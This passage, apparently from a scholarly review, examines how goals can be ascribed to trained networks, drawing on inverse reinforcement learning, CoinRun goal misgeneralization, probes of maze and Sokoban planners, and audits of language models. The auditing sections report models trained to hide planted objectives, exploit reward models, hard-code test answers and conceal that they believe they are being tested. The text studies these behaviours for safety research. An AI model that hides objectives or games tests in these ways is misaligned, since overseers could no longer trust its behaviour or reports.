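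Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that matters. Four squares with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 would lead to the same behaviour in every environment as the same squares with rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets of rewards differ only in scale and zero point. They call this harmless kind representational unidentifiability, and they include the constant reward in it. The kind that matters, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any we have looked at.

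In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, less rewarding and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen its path. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. In one maze, the agent settles at y, four steps away, when x is eleven steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 per step, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21%, because x takes seven more steps to reach.

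An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could recover the whole reward, up to a choice of units. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of squares in a knockout tournament until only the best is left, and a second tournament finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. On a grid of 100 squares, each tournament takes seven rounds, and ten rounds of gambles fix every square's value to about a thousandth of the range. Each round uses one environment, so the whole procedure takes 24.

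Real experimenters have less freedom. When Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in simulated ten-by-ten grids with a top reward of 10, even the best method they tried with a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average. Results like theirs also assume that the agent knows how each new environment works and behaves optimally in it. The first assumption fails if someone rewires a grid network's controls, because the network's input shows new walls but not changes to the controls. The second rarely holds, since few trained networks are optimal, and this adds a worse kind of ambiguity.

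### Three readings of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They wrote about machines that infer what people want, but the argument applies to any policy. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits π when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π.

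Suppose a mouse always moves towards the cheese. This behaviour fits a mouse that values getting closer and chooses well, one that hates getting closer and chooses as badly as possible, and one that has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.

| Reading | Score for moving towards the cheese | Score for moving away | How the mouse chooses | What it does | What it would do if someone swapped the scores |
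|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational pursuit of R | 1 | 0 | takes the higher score | moves towards | moves away |
| Perfectly mistaken pursuit of −R | −1 | 0 | takes the lower score | moves towards | moves away |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | follows its rule whatever the scores | moves towards | moves towards |

Putting the mouse in more mazes doesn't help, because all three readings give the same move in every maze.

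Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goal the system has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A few extra instructions ("apply the planner to the reward") turn any pair that fits into the policy, and a few more turn the policy into the habit reading. So no pair can be much shorter than the habit reading, or than two other artificial pairs, one of which has the mouse perfectly mistaken at every step. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length, so we can't use simplicity to choose between a sensible reward and its opposite.

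They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer than any of these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to specify how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, supported by evidence but not proved. They conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires additional assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions, and that people share such assumptions without having learned them from observation.

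The habit reading conflicts less with ascribing a goal to the network than it seems to. Its program has to produce the right move in every maze, and the shortest way to do that may well be to work out a route to the cheese. In that case the program still contains the goal, even if we no longer call it one. The table's last column also shows that an intervention could distinguish habit from preference, if someone found the state that carries the scores.

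No intervention of that kind would separate R from −R, but it isn't clear that there is any difference to find. "Picks the highest score on a scale of attraction" and "picks the lowest score on a scale of aversion" look like two descriptions of the same machinery, and we normally say that a system prefers whatever it reliably steers towards. The distinction matters much more when a machine is meant to help a person who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper that assumes nothing about the person's rationality can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

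They also assume that the observer knows the policy in every situation. We hardly ever do. We have usually seen how the system behaves in a sample of situations, and want to know what it will do in others.

### How far behaviour constrains prediction

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer in that position can be sure of. They assume that the AI has a world model, meaning a set of assumptions about what causes what, and that this model is accurate about the effects of each decision in the training environment. They also assume that the AI picks the decision it expects to score highest on a measure the observer can see.

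In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Half of these patients do well on A, and all of them do well on B. The other patients do equally well on either. The hospital then wants to use the AI on people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it choose?

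| Patients, with blood pressure fixed | Doing well on A | Doing well on B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% who were already at that level | 1 in 2 | all |
| The other 60%, on one possible world model | none | 2 in 3 |
| The other 60%, on another possible world model | all | none |
| Everyone, on the world model that favours B | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone, on the world model that favours A | 80% | 40% |

Both world models are consistent with everything that happened in training. The AI has the same goal in both, and the observer knows that goal but still can't predict the AI's choice.

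Among the 40%, B's success rate is higher by 0.5, which contributes 0.2 to B's overall advantage. The training data contain nothing about how the other 60% would respond, so that group could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI's estimate of B's advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out treatment A only if the known contribution were larger than the unknown share. If the first group made up 80% of patients instead, with the same success rates, the known contribution would be 0.4 and the unknown share 0.2, and the AI would be certain to choose B. In a case like this one, the observer cannot predict the AI's choice with certainty unless more than half of the training cases already resemble the new conditions.

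Uncertainty about the goal widens the limits on B's advantage. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the AI has picked up its own notion of health, which is at least 90% likely to be satisfied whenever the official measure is. B's advantage then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's notion relates to the official one, the limits are −1 and 1, which rule nothing out. The same happens if the AI learns that something about its environment has changed but not how it changed. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range.

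These are limits on certainty. They allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived, but a real network may be much more likely to have learned one than another. Only experiments can show whether it is.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiment of this sort, from 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the networks generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still dodged as well as before, but it was wrong to describe them as trying to get the coin.

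Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels was enough to make the networks mostly go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the network still learned to collect coins anywhere.

Testing a network on one level with the coin halfway along gives more evidence about which goal it has than testing it on a million levels with the coin at the end. The same is true in training, because levels with the coin partway along are the only ones where a network that runs right gets less reward than one that goes for the coin.

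The result is also evidence that we can ascribe a goal even when the training data fit many. The 2% of levels with randomly placed coins were consistent with endless strange goals, such as "get the coin in levels that look like these, and run right in all the others", but the networks seem to have learned simply to get the coin. Two percent isn't always enough, though, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze networks needed about 10% with standard training. And when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, their network kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

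The network might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, since the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The network went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its destination. The critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, nevertheless gave its highest estimates just before the wall. One training run had thus produced two components with different tendencies, and we can predict what the player will do only from the component that chooses its moves.

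They also built a version of Fodor's frog example by training a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offering it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, the yellow object was also the line, so anyone who had watched only the training would have had to guess which one the network would choose.

### What the training was for

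Some philosophers think a system's history determines which goal it has, even when its past behaviour fits several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that the content of a mental state depends on functions, and a thing's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Ruth Millikan is one of their main defenders. These theories allow for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A pineal gland that can't produce melatonin still has the function of producing it, and if a frog's snapping is for catching flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

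Fodor's frog example was meant to show that a system's history can't settle which of several goals it has. Defenders of the historical approach can reply that selection depends on causes. Frogs survived because what they swallowed fed them, not because it was black, just as hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they thump. This reply rules out black dots as the frog's target, but it doesn't settle whether the target is flies or food. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories.

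On the causal version, the CoinRun network's goal is to collect the coin, because the game awarded points for touching the coin and none for being on the right. A network that runs past a coin is therefore malfunctioning. This is a reasonable account of what the network is for, but it fails to predict what the network does when the coin is not at the right-hand end of the level, which is when we most need a prediction.

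Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses history to decide whether a system has a goal at all. He compares AlexNet, which learned to label pictures, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. AlexNet's trainers gave it the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN saw only changes in the score. It estimated the value Q of each action a in each state s, and after every move it adjusted the estimate in the direction of

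R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the move's own estimate is 0. The result is 9, so the estimate goes up, and credit passes back to a move that only made later points possible. For Butlin, a system has goals if it learned its behaviour through a process that was sensitive in this way to what its outputs lead to.

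On Butlin's account, DQN keeps its goals after training stops, but a network that learned to copy DQN's every move from examples has none, and neither would a perfect replica that came about by chance. Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict the next word have goals, because their outputs don't affect what they see next in training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could give them goals.

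If DQN and its copy have the same weights, they will play every game identically, so Butlin's distinction can't improve our predictions about a network whose weights we can run. Butlin says that his account covers only one of the senses in which activities have goals. A network's training history is still useful evidence when we don't know how the network will behave in new conditions, because we can learn from it which features always went together in training.

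### Goals that depend on the surroundings

A different answer is that a system's goal depends partly on its surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there who were internally just like us felt thirsty, they would be thinking about that liquid, not water. Philosophers call this view externalism, and Rajcic and Søgaard apply it to goals. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is aware only of searching for something yellow. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows that they are the same.

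On this view, the grid network's goal is to reach the cheese when the network is in the maze and the charger when it is in the warehouse. The frog's goal is to catch flies, as long as it lives where the black dots are flies.

A drawback of this view is that a system's goal can change when we move it, even though nothing inside it has changed. To predict what the mouse will do in a room with a lemon and a piece of white cheese, we should carry over "it goes to yellow things" from the old maze rather than "it wants cheese". An externalist can accept this because describing what a system is achieving in its current environment is a different task from predicting what it will do elsewhere.

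### No further fact

The remaining answer is that nothing settles the matter beyond what would show up in behaviour. Dennett took this view of the two rival accounts of Ella. Rosenberg reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He accepts Fodor's argument that a causal history can't single out one content, and infers that brain states don't have a single determinate content. (He goes on to deny that they are about anything, but the indeterminacy doesn't depend on that.)

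According to Rosenberg, natural selection only removes things. If a harmful gene sits next to a useful one on a chromosome, the two are inherited together, and selection cannot remove the harmful one until a break in the DNA separates them. Similarly, the tendencies to run right and to get the coin were linked in CoinRun until moving the coin separated them.

This seems right about a network's past behavior, but its weights also determine what it would do in situations it hasn't encountered. The CoinRun network was already disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one.

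Knowing all of a system's dispositions may still leave open which goal it has. For example, a frog that never learns to tell pellets from flies might want flies, or it might want black dots. If the two accounts agree about everything the frog would ever do, I can't see what a forecaster loses by treating them as one.

### When it matters which goal we choose

For prediction, the choice between two ascriptions matters only if they disagree about a situation the system might meet. If nothing else in the game has a value, we can predict the same behavior from a network whether we say it values the coin at 1 or at 10. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, we can also predict the same behavior whether we say the network's goal is the coin or that end. The choice between those two goals matters to a designer who is about to move the coin, because they then lead to different predictions.

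Two descriptions of a warehouse robot's goal might predict different behavior in only one situation in a thousand, but the difference could matter a great deal if a person is standing in front of the charger in that situation.

An engineer should begin with the situations where a wrong prediction would do the most harm, identify which plausible goals would lead to different behavior there, and build a test to distinguish between them. If the test would be too dangerous, or nobody can create the conditions in advance, it is better to leave the goal undecided and check that the system would be safe under each candidate than to pick the most likely one and plan around it.

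## What has been found inside networks

When nobody can safely create the situation that would distinguish two goals, an engineer might hope to tell them apart by looking inside the network. Researchers have learned a good deal this way, but they can often detect information in a network without being able to use it to redirect its behavior.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a variant of the corner-going network. Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares, not always in the corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The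 network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. It therefore seems to have two goals, and which one it pursues depends on the maze.

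About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found eleven whose high values move with the cheese. They then ran the network in one maze while replacing these eleven channels with their values from another. At the square where the routes separate, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels influence the network's moves mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though they must carry something else too.

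The researchers could also redirect the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a high value. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top right corner. They measured the effect with the average probability (a geometric mean) that the network would take each step towards the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At those rates, the network would complete a ten-step path 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

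Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant, distributed and retargetable. The evidence for redundancy is good, but it is less clear that the eleven channels, which record where the cheese is, represent a goal. If a mouse ran to a picture of cheese projected onto a wall, we would say that the picture had fooled it, not that it had a new goal. Editing the channels may similarly have changed the network's record of where the cheese is without giving it a new goal.

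If the network's goal was to reach a particular square, then the edit did change its goal, because the network now pursues a different square. But then moving the real cheese also changes its goal, and we can no longer say that it was pursuing the cheese all along.

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing a goal. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference, a "cheese vector", from the activations while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. However, the effect was often the same as if there had been no cheese in that spot, so the subtraction may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese rather than from pursuing it. They made a similar vector for the top right corner by comparing the maze with a copy whose corner was higher up. Adding this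 vector drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away, and adding the cheese vector didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese. Each vector worked in only one direction, which suggests that it captures part of what draws the network to each place.

### A language model's blurred map

Arghal and colleagues used a non-linear probe to read a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B. The map was correct for roughly 70% of squares across grid sizes. The probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the target, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from the real target, including on 15-by-15 grids.

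Probe results also depend on when the probe is applied. After the model wrote out the reasoning it produces before each move, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's success at reading the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A researcher who probed only after the reasoning would have learned more about the model's next move but less about where it was trying to go.

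The main evidence that the model was pursuing the target with an imperfect map is that, on average, more than half of the moves it got wrong on the true grid were right on the map decoded by the probe. The reverse comparison, which Arghal and colleagues also made, weakens this evidence. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the true grid, depending on its size. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Some of the map's errors therefore come from the probe. Some matches will also be due to chance, since in an open grid two of the four moves usually lead towards the target.

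Replacing the model's activations with those from another grid never changed its moves in 456 attempts at a single layer, but always changed them when done at every layer at once.

Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as showing it another grid, so we should expect the model to make the other grid's move. The failure at single layers is more informative, but it can be explained by later parts of the text still drawing on the original grid through the unchanged layers. These results don't show that the goal is spread across all the layers, and neither identifies a state that marks the target as the thing to reach.

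### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Networks with a certain recurrent design, which carry internal activity from one step to the next, learn to play very well from rewards alone. They play even better when given a few extra steps to compute before moving, which suggests that they plan.

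Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than from the picture of the level. Together, the predicted directions trace routes from boxes to targets, which the network extends and revises over the first few steps.

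To test whether the routes guide the network's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. The player took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, and pushed a box the long way round in 56 to 81%. With random vectors of similar size, these rates were 28 to 34% for the player and 4 to 32% for the box.

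Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. For each kind of information, the table shows how well their probe read it and how often an edit based on that probe changed the network's move to match. Reading is measured by F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 100 being perfect. In the last column, an edit counts as a success if any of the alternatives the researchers tried worked.

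| What the probe reads | Reading score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Of the items in the table, the next target is the closest to an immediate goal. The probe could read it moderately well, but editing it hardly ever had the intended effect. The gap between reading and editing was even wider for the player and the next box.

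Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain part of this gap. They found individual channels that directly record where the boxes and the player will go. Editing these channels redirected the player in 53.2% of cases and boxes in 86.3%, compared with 20.7% and 82.5% for probe-based edits. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Training a probe favors any channel that helps it predict, whether or not the network uses that channel to choose its moves.

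Identifying the channels made it possible to work out how the network plans. It starts partial routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other, a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network they studied shows that a trained network can pursue a learned goal through internal reasoning, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues had discussed. They also found that what the network values differs from what its trainers rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a planned route in the network does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer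 of two routes.

When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that, which is strong evidence that it has a goal. The routes in its plans end at targets, which is good evidence about which goal it has. However, the edits changed only the route, not the destination, and Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if the network went on to solve the level.

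The preference for targets may be built into the weights. The network has filters that start a route segment beside anything that looks like a target, and changing those filters to respond to a different floor marking might give it a new goal. Its ability to plan seems separable from its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and a network trained on ten-by-ten levels then solved a 40-by-40 level with its goal unchanged.

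### Why a readable state may not be a goal

A state that can be read from a network may still not be a goal variable, because the network may not use it or may use it for something else.

| What a researcher edits | What happens if the edit works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information the network doesn't use | The network's behaviour stays the same | Some of the channels that the Sokoban probes relied on |
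| The position of the target | The network goes where the target now seems to be | The eleven cheese channels |
| A plan | The network reaches the same end by another route | The Sokoban path channels |
| A goal | The network seeks something different, with its map and abilities intact | The route planner's destination line |

To tell whether an edit changed a network's goal or its representation of where things are, we could check whether the network still represents the old target's location. Suppose the edited network moves past the cheese towards a gem, but a reliable probe can still read the cheese's correct location from the network's activations. We would then have reason to say that the network had stopped pursuing the cheese, rather than that it no longer represented where the cheese was.

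The maze and Sokoban networks are unpromising places to look for an internal goal variable, because each was trained on only one task and so had little use for one.

### Objectives that researchers planted

Researchers can also plant a known objective in a network and test whether others can find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams that knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (networks that express activations as combinations of a few features from a long list), attempts to get the model to reveal the objective in conversation, and searches of its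 training data. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

The successful teams had no list of candidate objectives, but they had training data that was almost as useful, because it included documents describing the flaws in reward models that the model had learned to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing it in advance, but not that they could have found it from the activations alone.

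Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of methods. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each version and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour was right.

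The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The best method, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Tools that read or edited activations were less useful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone.

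The investigators' main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated at programming by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with one, so an auditor with a good shortlist of candidate objectives has a large advantage.

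A bad shortlist of possible goals can mislead investigators. Some investigators received summaries of conversations from a tool whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. They questioned the model about a third as often as other investigators, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the others almost never raised. Their success rate fell to 30.9%. Similarly, someone who expects a network's goal to be power or reward may overlook a stranger goal plainly visible in the evidence.

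In one experiment, the features that tracked a model's objective also controlled whether it appeared. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment, which used three planted objectives: promoting a fictional dessert, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's activations that a set of ordinary reference features could account for, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. This revealed features that were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the model was displaying its objective. Suppressing them reduced the rate at which the objective appeared from 100% to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so they affect the output while the model is writing.

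This is much better evidence than a successful probe, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and had transcripts that showed it. They also removed an objective without replacing it, and a model that had merely lost the ability to mention the dessert would behave the same way. If someone could edit those features so that the model promoted a different brand just as skilfully, it would be much harder to deny that they had found a goal variable.

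Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of a network's representations, whereas behaviour that emerges during ordinary training might be more spread out.

### When a search finds nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups lay in different places. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their choice of probe could explain this result, but they think goals are not directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

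The networks' weights must contain the information, since they determine how each network sorts every point. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on a few examples. The task is hard for the probe to identify because many different settings of the weights sort the points in exactly the same way.

This can make a probe fail. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. It must keep the input's sign for one task and reverse it for the other.

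| *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | keeps the sign |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | keeps the sign |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | reverses the sign |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | reverses the sign |

For each task, *a* is positive in one network and negative in the other, and so is *b*. No weighted sum of the two weights can separate the tasks, so a linear probe must fail, but the product of the weights does separate them. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but this is harder in larger networks. Ten units in a middle layer, for example, can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does, and a thousand examples cover very few of them.

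The null result is therefore evidence that raw weights are a poor input for a probe, not that the networks contained nothing to find. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we shouldn't expect a goal to occupy the same place in every network. That is a problem for training a goal detector on some networks and using it on others, but less of a problem for studying one network closely, as the Sokoban researchers did.

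In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tried and failed to train a probe to read the value the network assigned to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans by value. A year later, most of the same researchers argued that the strength of a planned route's activations serves as a rough value, and that competing routes suppress one another accordingly. The network may therefore not have needed the separate estimate that the probe was trained to find.

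A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour when the method used is more likely to find one that exists. Suppose we think it 50% likely that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and that the investigator never reports one that isn't there. If a method that finds 58% of these behaviours finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30%. On the models hardest to investigate, the average success rate across methods was 22.2%, and at that rate a failed search would leave the probability at about 44%. These rates come from planted behaviours, so they may be too optimistic for goals that arise in ordinary training.

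### Translating activity into text

Interpretability researchers now expect to explain less of a network than they once did. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

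Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. On three tests with models that were keeping a secret, these language models did better than other methods that examine a model's internals, and on two of the three they matched or beat the best methods that don't.

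Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This tool is the closest thing yet to Chalmers's thought logger. With it, an automated auditor could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. Anthropic also used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

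One reason to be cautious about such descriptions is that training rewards a description if the second model can rebuild the activation from it, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. One reason to quickly improve tools for looking inside models, according to Lindsey, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less and less.

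Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks do not pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons at random, as researchers had thought. The last layer of one well-known image model had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for networks in general, a complete account of them may be easier to reach than it seems. But the Sokoban network also had readable channels, and researchers still had to study the weights between them to find out how it planned.

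A written description that mentions a goal is a hypothesis about the network, and we can use the pair of language models to test it directly. Suppose a maze network's activity was described as "heading for the cheese". We could change "cheese" to "gem", have the second model turn the new description into an activation, and put that activation back into the network. If the network then went to the gem in many different mazes, wherever we put the gem, and still found its way around the walls, we would have good evidence that the original description had captured its goal.

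## What evidence supports goal ascriptions to language models

When a maze network runs to the cheese, it is clear what is pursuing the cheese, but with a chatbot there are several candidates. A company trains a language model, runs copies of it on many machines, and opens each conversation with instructions that users may never see. If the chatbot keeps recommending one brand of phone, the goal of selling that phone might belong to the trained network, to a character the network produces, or to the deployed system, including its instructions.

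### What would have the goal

"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) argues that a chatbot is playing a character. In one of its examples, the game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. On this view, a chatbot that begs us not to switch it off is playing a character that wants to survive, which doesn't imply that the network wants anything.

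This account suited models that had mostly learned to continue human text. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, which rewards the same network for its results in many roles, so a tendency could now carry over from one character to another.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside whether chatbots really have minds and says that a system has a "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as coming from that desire. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for what we are talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a thread that may pass between machines. Chalmers chooses the thread, which the memory of one conversation holds together. Goldstein and Levinstein considered a similar reply, that each conversation may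 involve a different agent. Congdon thinks that the search for a physical location fails, and that somebody will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025) approaches the question through interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, which is closely related to the intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald had already applied interpretationism to language models in "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" (2024).

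If we judge goal ascriptions by how well they explain behaviour, we can look for what has a goal by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps recommending phones. If the recommendations stop when we delete the instructions about phones, the goal of selling phones belonged to the deployed system, and the network may have had only the goal of following instructions. If the recommendations appear whenever the chatbot speaks as a cheerful shop assistant, whatever its other instructions, the goal belongs to that character. If they continue however we change the instructions and the character, we should ascribe the goal to the network. More than one of these ascriptions can be true at once, just as a shop can be trying to sell phones while its assistant is trying to keep a job.

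### Chimpanzees and scheming

Many published claims about the goals of language models concern scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers thought she had coined a phrase, but they hadn't counted how often she made meaningless combinations of signs.

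The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace proposed that the animals were just producing signs for things they liked until a treat arrived, an explanation earlier researchers hadn't tested.

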